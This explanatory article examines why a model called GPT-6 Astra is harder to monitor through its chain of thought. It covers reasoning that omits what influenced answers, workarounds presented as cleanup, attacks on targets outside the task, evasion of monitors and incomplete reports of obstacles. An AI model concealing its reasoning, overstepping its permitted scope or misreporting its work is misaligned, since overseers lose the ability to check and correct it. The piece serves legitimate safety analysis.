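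With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number with no room for working. OpenAI points to tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that Astra's no-CoT *time horizon* may be about ten times longer than before. A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person. If a model could previously do a three-minute task without writing anything, it could do half-hour tasks after a tenfold increase. The model would then no longer need text for some tasks that used to require it, so the argument from limited computation would not apply to those tasks.

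In the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. With both models at medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter, and it scored lower on almost every test.

Longer reasoning closed much, but not all, of the gap. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found the same problem in medical diagnoses. Astra's final answers to the health questions did acknowledge the opinion more often than Sol's, so some of the disclosure had moved from the reasoning to the answer. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround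 as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

Monitors given only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with Sol, although part of that gain came from flaws in the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse.

Monitorability fell further in adversarial tests, where OpenAI gave models a reason to avoid detection. Monitors that could see the model's actions still did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The chain of thought therefore still seems to be a bottleneck for tasks too hard to do without writing, and OpenAI suggests that the risk may mostly be limited to easier tasks.

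### Better behaviour, with less to check it by

Mills (2026) wrote in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Astra did score better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
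| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row needs the most caution, because OpenAI judged misalignment in those tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour the monitor missed. The first three rows are less affected because they depend on what the model did.

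A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When neither model voiced suspicion, serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra than for Sol. But this check also relies on the chain of thought, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention its suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw the same suspicion in 50.6% of Astra's runs at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

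AISI found worse behaviour in simulated cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed, but often went beyond it. A monitor could have read about these limits in the reasoning, but nothing forced Astra to respect them.

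### What OpenAI thinks caused the change

In September, OpenAI could not fully explain the rise in controllability. Controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern in earlier models and in the March study. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought directly. It was also "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the difference in controllability.

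OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months later, studies four possible influences on monitorability. It uses two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that predicts text better | Raises no-CoT capability |
| Some architectural changes | Raise no-CoT capability |
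| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can raise controllability |

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Earlier research on 12 models also found only a loose link between controllability and monitorability. No-CoT capability is probably the more direct warning sign, because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't need to write down.

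### Better prediction or a deeper network?

Pretraining lowers a model's *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the drop is like going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.2.

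People leave out steps when they write. To predict the next word after "17 boxes of 24 eggs, so altogether", a model has to do the multiplication in a single pass. Training a model to predict text better may therefore also train it to do more steps without writing them out, whatever its architecture.

Pachocki (2026) treats pretraining as the main source of a model's abilities, and in *An Alien Mind* describes reasoning training as "unlocking" a pretrained model's capacity to form chains of thought. If no-CoT capability also comes mainly from pretraining, any company that builds a better predictor will run into the same problem, with or without loops. draganover argues that lower perplexity consistently goes with higher no-CoT capability, and asks every leading company to publish both figures.

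However, such a correlation can't show which difference is responsible, because newer models often differ in size, depth and training data as well as perplexity. The perplexity figures are also questionable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and improved again only from GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of this curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubts but considers possible.

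Critics put more weight on OpenAI's choice of architecture. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the position paper about chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. According to Understanding AI, they had warned that OpenAI might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. The argument is that the more a model can compute before each token, the sparser its text becomes and the less an overseer can learn from it. Korbak also co-authored the November study, which he worked on while at OpenAI.

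OpenAI and its critics disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's September denial was about controllability, while the critics' argument is about no-CoT capability. The November study found that some architectural changes do raise no-CoT capability, and because it rose together with controllability in Astra, an architectural change might still have affected controllability indirectly. A good way to settle the question would be to train two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and compare what each can do without a chain of thought.

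Even if loops raise a model's capability without chain of thought, they may be no worse than other ways of making a network deeper. Running 28 layers twice gives about the same opaque serial depth as stacking 56 different layers, so by that measure any objection to the loop applies equally to the 56-layer network.

In practice, loops make depth easier to add than extra layers do, because extra layers need more parameters and memory, while extra passes need only more time. Developers can also vary the number of passes. According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai is studying a version that would run more loops on harder problems, where a model would otherwise most need to reason in text. Repeating the same layers may also suit calculations that repeat the same step, such as a long sum, though depth alone doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use it this way.

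### Can OpenAI reverse the trend?

One option is to make models write longer chains of thought. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

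OpenAI is also investigating whether future training runs can reverse the rise in controllability. It is looking at training that encourages monitorability, the aim of the method by Anwar and colleagues, and at monitors that read a model's activations. In the system card, it committed not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. The card includes no figure for that limit.

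OpenAI's next models have not reversed the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The newer model performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi expects that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.
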